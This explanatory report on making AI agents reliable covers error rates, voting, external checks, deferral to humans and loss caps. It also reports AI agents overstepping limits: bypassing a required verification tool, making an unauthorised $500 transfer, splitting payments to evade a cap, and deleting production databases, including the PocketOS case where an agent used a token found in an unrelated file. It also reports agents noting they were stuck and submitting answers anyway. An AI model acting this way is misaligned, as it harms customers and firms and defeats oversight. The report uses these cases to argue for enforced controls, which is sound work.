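The test also rests on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, and the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same for long tasks as for short ones. Even then, Zhao can interpret the result as a change in hazard within a task only if the first steps of a long task are no harder than the first steps of a short one.

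### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested that last assumption and found that it failed. Each problem gave a model a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model had to multiply its current number by the next entry in one list, then add the next entry in the other. The short version had 24 steps. The long version had 48, starting with the same 24.

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 such problems and ran the short and long versions of each eight times. In the first experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs (87%) but only 573 of 800 long runs (72%). In two more experiments with new problems, accuracy was 9.5 to 14 percentage points lower in the long version. In a fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 31.5 points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps instead of 48.

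On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists caused most of the drop, although they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). When Zhao kept the lists long and changed only how many results the model had to give, the difference was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists caused about half of the drop, and asking for more results also made a clear difference.

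When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. A firm could split an agent's work into short tasks like this, but it would need a way to check each intermediate result before passing it on.

Zhao's experiments show that early steps can get harder inside a longer task. But both models are small, and the tasks were arithmetic with no tools, so the experiments don't show how much harder early steps get for a current agent doing office work.

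*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested models on tasks that require tools, which is closer to an agent's normal work. In one task, a model had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each point to discover the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four steps, 87% of the time on eight steps and 13% on sixteen. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, doubling the length from eight steps would have cut its success rate only to 76% (0.87²). DeepSeek-V3 also fell further than expected, from 67% to 27% instead of 45%, but GPT-4o-mini did not. All the success rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 trials at each length, too few for a precise comparison.

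Mittal also reports that accuracy per step, pooled across long tasks, fell from 58% in the first third of a task to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But a hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed, while these figures include steps taken after a mistake. Mittal found that models rarely recovered from mistakes, so many later steps were wrong because of an earlier error. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the chance of a first error stayed constant.

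One of Mittal's findings seems to contradict Zhao's. On other tasks in Mittal's study, success declined faster when models saw only a shortened history of their work. A likely explanation is that Zhao restarted the task from a result known to be correct, whereas Mittal's models had to carry their own results forward with less of their earlier work to refer to. Deleting old messages therefore won't necessarily make an agent more reliable.

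Mittal's success rates don't apply to agents in use today because the models are old, the tasks are artificial, and a single wrong step usually ruins the answer. Firms also shouldn't use Mittal's projection of 42% success on eight-step tasks. It supposedly follows from an average success rate of 61% per step, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%.

### What a firm can learn from a published horizon

Suppose a refund takes a person five minutes and an agent has a published 50% horizon of 20 hours. Under a constant hazard, the agent would fail on 0.29% of refunds, or about 350 of the desk's 120,000 a year. With a κ of 0.6, it would fail on 2.6%, or about 3,100. The published horizon is consistent with both failure rates, and either would mean more than the 120 failures a year that a 99.9% standard would allow.

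Under the constant-hazard model, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 350 hours, or roughly two months of full-time human work, to succeed at half-hour tasks 99.9% of the time. In May, METR considered its measurements reliable only up to 16 hours.

Even these estimates assume that agents find shorter tasks steadily easier. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that fails too often on half-hour tasks may therefore do little better on different three-minute tasks. This finding doesn't apply to dividing one long task into checked pieces, as Zhao did, because the steps themselves stay the same.

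A firm's own work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. If those tasks averaged three hours and the hazard were constant, the agents' 80% horizon would be about 52 minutes.

The real figure seems to be much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's internal data with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. Naam calculates that this horizon is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The ratio depends heavily on the extrapolation, but the 12-minute estimate reflects agents' work inside the company. Here too, the mix of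 tasks may explain much of the gap, since Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks.

A firm can more easily use a published 50% horizon to rule out an agent than to justify using one. If an agent completes 20-hour tasks only half the time, the firm can safely conclude that it won't reach a 99.9% success rate on ten-hour tasks. But to find out whether the agent can reach that rate on five-minute refunds, the firm has to run tests on its own refunds.

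A time horizon counts all failures alike, whether the agent gives up harmlessly or pays the wrong customer. A firm that needs 99.9% reliability may only need it for errors that cost money, and an agent that stops and asks when it is stuck could meet that standard while completing far fewer than 99.9% of its tasks. For the remaining errors, if the hazard is constant, halving the chance of failure at each step, for example by having several runs vote on it, doubles the length of task the agent can complete at any given reliability.

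## How can an agent's errors be made rarer?

A firm can make an agent's errors rarer without waiting for a better model. It can split the work into small steps and have several runs vote on each one, check the results with something other than the agent, or have the agent ask a person when it is unsure.

Voting removes random errors at a modest cost, but it can't correct a mistake that every voter makes, and language models share many of their mistakes. Fixed rules and other checks that don't rely on a model can catch some of these shared mistakes. Agents used to be clearly weak at asking for help, but the best ones improved considerably during 2026.

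### A million steps without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model.

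MAKER works as follows:

- Decomposition: each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which MAKER passes to the next call.
- Voting: MAKER repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer, and then uses that answer.
- Discarding: MAKER throws away any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and calls the model again.

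To calculate the effect of voting, suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Voting ends when either answer leads by k votes.

- If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has received w + k right ones. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w.
- Turn every right vote in that sequence into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one, and the wrong answer wins. The new sequence has probability p^w × (1−p)^(w+k).
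- The original sequence is therefore (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair, the right answer is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one.
- The two chances add up to 1, so:

Success per step = 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)

To find the chance of completing the whole task, raise this to the power of the number of steps. For p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

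| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Success on the whole task | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

If an agent gets 99% of steps right, requiring an answer to lead by one more vote adds about one call per step and makes a wrong step 99 times rarer. Shorter tasks need a smaller lead. The same agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time without voting, but 99% of the time if each answer needs a lead of two. In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was around 1 in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

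Voting costs this little only because MAKER splits the task so finely. If one call covered 100 moves, it would usually get at least one wrong, and two calls would rarely give the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of steps on which several votes were wrong together. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same steps. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole run. Without strict discarding, this happened considerably more often. Even with strict discarding, one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

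### Where voting stops working

The puzzle is almost ideally suited to voting. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a 10-disk version and found that their failures fitted a gradual accumulation of small random errors, which voting is designed to remove, rather than a breakdown in reasoning. Given the strategy, each move also has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by comparing text. The current position contains all the information the model needs. A wrong vote does no harm, because no disk moves until voting has ended.

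Voting could also work for some office tasks. Whether a purchase falls within a 30-day refund window has one right answer, so a firm could have several runs vote on it. But two good replies to an angry customer may not share a sentence, so the votes can't be counted unless another model judges whether the replies mean the same thing. The fact that decides a case may also be in an old email that nobody passed to that step. Someone also has to work out the steps. Meyerson and colleagues gave MAKER the strategy, and they leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split up this way.

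A firm also has to hold the vote before the agent acts. If five runs each decide on a refund and then pay it, the customer gets five refunds.

Another problem is that real steps are rarely equally hard. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried step-by-step voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. Most moves were easy for the models, but on a few of them OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Voting lowers the success rate on such steps. If p is 0.4, the formula gives 40% with a single vote, 23% with a lead of three and 2% with a lead of ten.

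With 11 pieces on each side, which takes 143 moves, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 13 pieces, or 195 moves, o4-mini never succeeded, even with voting. The same method had completed a million easy steps, but it failed on fewer than 200 here because a handful were hard. An average success rate per step doesn't show whether a task contains such steps, so a firm that wants to use voting should look for the steps its agent usually gets wrong.

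When the votes on a move disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead and counted the moves in those plans as votes. This raised success on the 195-move puzzle to 76%. But the model plans ahead only when the votes disagree, so this method doesn't catch a mistake on which they all agree.

### Checks outside the agent

A check reduces errors according to the share that it misses:

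Errors that remain = errors before the check × share of errors the check misses

The refund-desk agent makes 600 ordinary errors a year. A check that catches 80% of them leaves 120. A second check that also catches 80% would leave 24, but only if the errors the first one missed are no harder for the second to catch.

| Check | Example at the refund desk | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
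|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Run new refund software on past cases with known answers | Errors in the situations tested | Errors in any other situation |
| Fixed rule | Reject a refund if the order belongs to a different customer | Every breach of the rule that shows in the firm's records | A refund that breaks no rule but is undeserved |
| Formal proof | Prove that the payment software never pays twice for one order | Every violation of the proved property, for any input | A mistake in how the firm defined that property |
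| Second model | Ask another model whether the refund fits the policy | Errors that require reading and judgement to spot | Mistakes that both models make |

Tests, rules and proofs don't misread a customer's email as a model might, but they cover only what somebody thought to write down. They may also raise false alarms. A rule that wrongly blocks 2% of the desk's refunds creates 2,400 extra cases a year for staff.

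A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, and a computer can check the proof. Formal proofs are better suited to the software around an agent than to the agent's decisions. Nobody can define a fair refund precisely enough to prove that an agent always grants one, but "no more than one payment per order" is easy to define. If the payment software reliably enforces that limit, an agent that repeats a refund after an unclear error message can't pay the customer twice.

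The agent must not be able to avoid the check. In one *AgentAbstain* test, Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required verification tool by using a different one. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each acknowledged that the verification tool was missing and then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends enforcing an agent's operating rules through permissions and independent checks that the agent can't waive. An instruction in the prompt to verify every payment would not meet that standard.

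### Errors that models share

A second model can check things that no fixed rule covers, but it may make the same mistake as the agent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of false claims that each model accepts as true, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors:

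Both accept a false claim = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1−p1) × p2(1−p2))

Suppose an agent and its checker each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%, and the checker would catch nine in ten of the agent's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, and the checker would catch fewer than six in ten.

A firm should choose the most accurate checker it can get and treat its coming from a different developer as a small bonus. In tests of 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that using a different developer's checker lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' judgements. In the example, that reduces the share of false claims both models accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates to 5% would reduce it to 2.0%, even at the higher correlation. In the actual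 tests, using a different developer's checker reduced the share from 9.8% to 8.9% under that method and slightly increased it under another.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two models both say yes to both questions, they must share an error. After correcting for models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors this way, depending on the dataset. A refund desk could use this method by asking whether a purchase is inside the refund window and, separately, whether it is outside. The method misses the error if both models confidently and consistently get the dates wrong.

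Adding more voters doesn't solve the problem. Let β be the share of tasks on which every voter makes the same mistake, and let q be the chance that a vote is right on the other tasks. If q is above 50%, then:

Error rate after voting = β + (1 − β) × 1/(1 + (q/(1−q))^k)

The second part shrinks towards zero as the required lead k grows, but β stays the same. If β is 0.1% and q is 99%, the refund desk makes about 1,319 errors a year with a single vote, 132 with a lead of two, and 120 with a lead of either three or ten. Even a tiny β is serious on a longer task. If all of MAKER's votes were wrong on one step in a million, its chance of solving the puzzle with p = 0.99 and k = 4 would fall from 99% to 35%.

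*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that if every model gets a question wrong, no system that picks one of their answers can get it right, whether it picks by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Estimating this share from how often pairs of models failed together would have given only 2.3%, so a firm that tests its models in pairs may underestimate how often they all fail.

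This result may be less serious than it looks. Some of the 17 problems may have had a wrong answer key, which would make every model appear to fail. And even when all the models are wrong, they may give different answers, so a firm can notice that something is wrong.

Often, though, models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The agreement was stronger between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. As models improve, they should make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be ones a second model would also make.

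In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right 98.4% of the time, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often went to that option.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models contains. For n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r:

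Effective number of votes = n/(1 + (n−1) × r)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time.

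People can disagree about what a sentence implies, so some of those 51 answers may be defensible. But differences in question difficulty don't explain most of the correlation. Across Kohli's three datasets, they accounted for at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent voters.

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safe by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers work separately from one specification, then ran all 27 versions on a million test inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their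 failures were independent, because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Since people who work separately can make the same mistakes, models trained on much of the same text probably will too.

Voting can still remove random errors. MAKER needed only one model because most of its errors were random and didn't recur when it repeated the call. A firm can check whether its own agent's errors are random by running the same task several times. If the wrong answers vary, voting will remove most of them. If the agent keeps giving the same wrong answer, the firm needs a different kind of check, such as comparing the refund with its own sales records.

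### When an agent should ask

Some errors get past every automatic check, but an agent may still have reason to suspect that it is about to make one. It can then defer, which means stopping to ask a person instead of acting.

Suppose the agent is right with probability p, a wrong action costs L, and asking costs c. If the person always gives the right answer, the rule follows directly:

- Expected cost of acting = (1−p) × L
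- Cost of asking = c
- Ask if (1−p) × L > c, or equivalently if p < 1 − c/L

If a mistake costs $2,000 and a review costs $10, the agent should ask for a review whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 10/2,000, or 99.5%. For a $50 mistake the threshold is only 80%, and for a $500,000 mistake it is 99.998%. A firm should set the threshold for each action by what a mistake could cost, rather than use one threshold for everything the agent does.

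Human reviewers also make mistakes, so an agent should defer to one only if its own expected loss exceeds the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of asking, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time and a mistake by either costs $2,000, the accuracy an agent needs to act alone falls from 99.5% to 98.5%. An agent that is right 99% of the time should therefore act alone, even though the stakes are high.

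The agent may also be able to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information before asking anyone. In one example, it should ask at once if the penalty for asking is at most 1.5 units, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. An agent handling a refund might check the order history before asking a manager about an unclear request. Searching won't help if only the customer knows what they meant.

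### Why confidence has to vary with the risk

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated. An agent that reports 99.9% confidence but is right 98% of the time will go ahead with a $2,000 decision without a review. Its expected loss is $40, four times the cost of a review.

Even a perfectly calibrated agent will waste money on reviews if it lacks discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks it is more likely to get wrong. For example, an agent might make ten mistakes in 1,000 tasks, at $2,000 per mistake. If it reports 99% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but it falls below the 99.5% threshold and has to ask for a review on every task. The table compares this with other ways of asking, on the assumption that a $10 review catches every mistake.

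| Agent's behaviour | Reviews | Mistakes left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 10 | $20,000 |
| Reports 99% every time, so always asks | 1,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Asks on 50 tasks that include 8 of the mistakes | 50 | 2 | $4,500 |
| Asks only on the 10 tasks it would get wrong | 10 | 0 | $100 |

Even imperfect discrimination more than halves the cost compared with reviewing everything. In the third row, the agent would be right on 84% of the tasks it refers and is right on 99.8% of the rest, so the firm has also set the threshold for referral in the right place. Unfortunately, the Princeton tests found that discrimination has improved less than calibration.

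The agent must also notice problems early enough to prevent harm. In *AgentAbstain*, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the customer without a seat. An agent should look for reasons to stop before its first irreversible action, even if it would normally discover them later in the task.

### Do agents ask when they should?

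For most of 2026, the answer was usually no. In April, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presented 300 programming and database tasks with essential information removed or contradictions added. One database task, for example, asked for the number of quick pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, played by another model, who supplied a missing fact only if the agent asked about that fact specifically.

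With all the information provided at the start, the models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%, mostly because they didn't notice that something was missing. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, although more than half of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps, but in 45% of one class of failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

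Models have improved rapidly since then. By early December, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Opus 4.6. The scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. They aren't directly comparable with the April figures, since Opus 4.6 scores higher on the leaderboard than it did in the paper. Still, the best models now solve about as many tasks with missing information as the April models did when given all the information.

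That is encouraging, but a firm usually gets only one attempt at a refund. The simulated colleague is also unusually helpful. Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, had 19 people work with agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of a simulated user's replies. The agents also weren't very good at choosing questions. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that made no difference. A firm that estimates the value of asking should therefore allow for questions that waste someone's time and answers that don't help.

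A firm can also change how often an agent asks questions, though the results depend on the product. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) gave coding agents detailed instructions on when and how to ask, and an extra tool for asking. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex responded best to being told it must ask, while Claude Code improved more when it was forbidden to infer missing answers from existing code. A firm that switches products may therefore have to rewrite its instructions and test them again.

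Sometimes the right decision is to refuse, or at least not to act yet. *AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, in which only one version gives the agent a reason to stop. Testing only one version could be misleading, because an agent could pass every task by always acting or always refusing. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop.

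Many of these agents failed even though they had the information they needed. In tasks where the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the agents that wrongly continued had already received it in a tool's output. Agents in some *BARC-Bench* runs likewise retrieved a restriction and then broke it. The models also stopped no more reliably when the task would change something than when it only required a report. A firm can't assume that an agent will be more careful when the stakes are higher, so its rule for when the agent must ask has to account for how serious a mistake would be.

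These 17 models are older than the leaders on HiL-Bench, and newer ones may do better. But skill at completing tasks did not predict restraint, so a firm shouldn't infer that a new model will stop when it should because it completes more tasks.

### Training for reliability

Ordinary training can encourage guessing. Suppose a model earns one point for completing a task and nothing for either failing or asking. A guess with even a 1% chance of success then earns more on average than a question. To discourage this, a developer can subtract r points for a wrong action and still give none for asking:

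- Average reward for acting = p − r × (1−p)
- Acting is better than asking if p > r/(1+r)

For the model to learn the 99.5% threshold, training would have to deduct 199 points for each mistake. This penalty reproduces the deferral rule if the model can estimate p accurately. If it can't, such a heavy penalty may teach it to ask about everything.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tried a gentler version on Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and completed more of the 30 tasks held back from training. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that it had learned something general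 about recognising gaps. However, the researchers had planted all the gaps themselves, so they knew which questions to reward. A firm would have to get that information from its own records, for example from refunds that managers later corrected.

The results in *AgentAbstain* also suggest that developers' choices matter. On tasks that called for stopping, accuracy rose by 13 percentage points between generations of Claude models and by 22 between generations of Gemini models. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping. A firm that upgrades its agent should therefore test both abilities.

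Training an agent to ask can't help when it is wrong but has no reason to doubt its answer. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions, with average confidence of about 85% and 78%. An agent at either level would still ask before a $2,000 decision, but at 85% it would go ahead with a $50 one. An agent that is wrong but more than 99.998% sure will go ahead even when the mistake costs $500,000.

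## How can the largest possible loss be capped before an agent acts?

A loss cap protects the firm even when the agent is confident and wrong. If the payment software rejects every refund above $200, the agent can't issue a $500,000 refund by mistake. A rule that tells the agent to stop and ask when it is unsure wouldn't prevent that error if the agent were confident.

A firm can cap payments tightly and cheaply if software outside the model enforces the cap on the combined spending of all the firm's agents. Damage that doesn't involve a payment is harder to cap. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database with a single command. A spending limit would not have stopped it, and the company needed to restrict what the agent could access. Many firms rely on human approval, but in a test with 1,053 people, reviewers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

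### Why an instruction is not a limit

A firm can tell an agent in its prompt never to refund more than $200. This instruction is more text for the model to take into account, which makes a larger refund less likely but not impossible. Payment software with a $200 limit compares the requested amount with the limit and rejects anything higher, regardless of which model sent the request or why.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two small or older open models under a rule that banned transfers over $1,000 and splitting payments to get round the limit. In one example, the model refused to transfer $2,000 when it could only chat, but sent $1,000 twice once it had a working transfer tool. The models are too old for their error rates to matter now, but the example shows why a firm has to limit the total as well as each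 transfer. Software that checks only the size of each transfer would let both payments through.

Enforcement also makes the choice of model matter less. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models from two providers on responses to computer security incidents. The models broke the same written policy at different rates, but a fixed check outside the model brought violations close to zero for both and kept the useful parts of their responses. All the violations concerned actions that needed approval, so the result provides little evidence about rules that are harder to express in code.

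A limit can also be stated without being enforced. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recounts how an agent deleted a production database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. The agent had acknowledged the freeze, but no software enforced it. The paper also reports that a cap in the researchers' own system didn't work, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. It recommends asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement code. At a refund desk, one such test is to request a $201 refund and see whether it goes through.

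The cap also has to cover every route to the same loss. A $200 limit on refunds achieves little if the agent can issue gift cards instead or edit the file that contains the limit.

### Calculating the largest possible loss

Suppose that software limits each refund to c dollars and the agent to r refunds a minute, and that it takes m minutes for someone to stop the agent. The largest loss follows in a few steps:

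- Refunds before the agent stops ≤ r × m
- Loss from those refunds ≤ c × r × m
- If the software also rejects any refund that would take the day's total above a budget B, loss ≤ B
- Since both limits apply, loss ≤ the smaller of B and c × r × m

An agent that can issue 30 refunds a minute, each capped at $200, can lose up to $60,000 if it takes someone 10 minutes to stop it. A daily budget of $5,000 caps the loss at that amount. The agent could use up the budget in 25 refunds, or 50 seconds, so a faster emergency stop would reduce the loss further only if someone could react within that time.

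The calculation contains no error rate, so it holds even if the agent gets every refund wrong or an attacker controls it. This makes it especially useful for severe errors, which are too rare for a firm to measure in tests.

| Limits in force | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| $200 per refund, nothing else | Unlimited |
| Also 30 refunds a minute, stopped after 10 minutes | $60,000 |
| The same, stopped after 8 hours | $2.88 million |
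| Also a $5,000 daily budget, stopped the same day | $5,000 |
| The same budget, but nobody notices for 30 days | $150,000 |

A daily budget refills, so an error that stays hidden for a month can cost 30 times that budget. A monthly budget would limit this loss. If a daily budget of $5,000 resets at midnight, an agent can also spend $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. Counting spending over the last 24 hours instead of the calendar day prevents this.

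### Many agents, one budget

Ten agents with a $5,000 budget each can lose $50,000 in total, and they may all go wrong on the same day for the same reason. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. A price alert then gave every agent a reason to buy at once.

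Every order stayed within its own limit, but the amount at risk exceeded the company's total limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. The individual limits were enough with ten agents, but with a thousand the amount at risk reached 48 times the total limit. A shared budget kept the amount at risk within the total limit in every run.

This works only if the software reserves the money before the agent acts. Otherwise two agents can both see that $200 is left and both spend it. Mohammadi also tested a system that stopped all the agents once observed losses reached the limit. Losses slightly exceeded the limit when the figures arrived immediately, and reached 2.2 times the limit when the figures were late by a twentieth of the simulated period.

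Reserving money from a shared budget before each order also stops attackers from evading limits by splitting a large transfer into small orders. When simulated attackers split a $1.5 million transfer this way, the limits on individual orders let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000. That total exceeded the $250,000 budget because the budget counted only 52% of each order's value, on the assumption that the company could recover the rest. If that assumption is wrong, the real loss can exceed the budget. A refund desk can avoid this problem by counting every refund at its full amount.

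Firms can cap the agent's own running costs in the same way. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and describes software that limits spending. Before each call to a model, the software reserves enough money to cover a high estimate of the call's cost, and it refuses the call if too little of the budget is left. The cap holds only if the estimate is high enough and the provider doesn't change its prices in the meantime.

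### What happened at Knight Capital

Stockbrokers faced the same problem long before AI agents. In late July 2012, the US broker Knight Capital installed new code incorrectly in its order-routing software. When the market opened on 1 August, some customers' orders triggered an old, defective function in that software. The router no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million.

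The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to control this risk. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* explains that brokers need controls that stop erroneous orders and orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The SEC found that Knight's controls could not stop its combined orders from exceeding its capital limit, and that the account receiving the trades was not linked to the automatic controls on the firm's overall exposure. A refund budget would fail in the same way if mistaken payments came out of an account that the budget didn't cover.

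Knight also lacked an adequate check just before orders went to the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That comparison would have revealed the mismatch almost immediately. At a refund desk, software could compare the number of refunds paid with the number of customers who asked for one. This kind of check doesn't require an estimate of a normal day's spending.

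Warnings were no substitute. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, and nobody acted on them.

Trading losses are easier to cap than losses from most agents' work, because every order has a price and passes through a few known gateways. Knight's router was also ordinary software with no AI in it, but a firm can limit what an AI model spends without predicting how the model might fail.

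### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened on Friday 24 April 2026:

- An agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which is meant for testing. It was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6.
- It ran into a credential that didn't match, and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.
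- It needed an access token to do this, so it went looking and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
- The token also allowed deletion. The agent sent one command, and Railway's interface carried it out without asking for confirmation.
- The volume held the live database. It was gone in nine seconds, along with the backups stored on it.

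On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent was instructed never to run destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't explicitly cover what the agent did, though most engineers would have understood the rule's purpose. Crane calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

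The deletion would have been prevented by least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. With a token that only allowed domain changes, the agent could not have deleted a database.

The two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens all had full power. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that customers could restrict a token to one project or one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to one environment would have saved the database only if the web domains were in a different environment, so PocketOS needed a token restricted by type of action.

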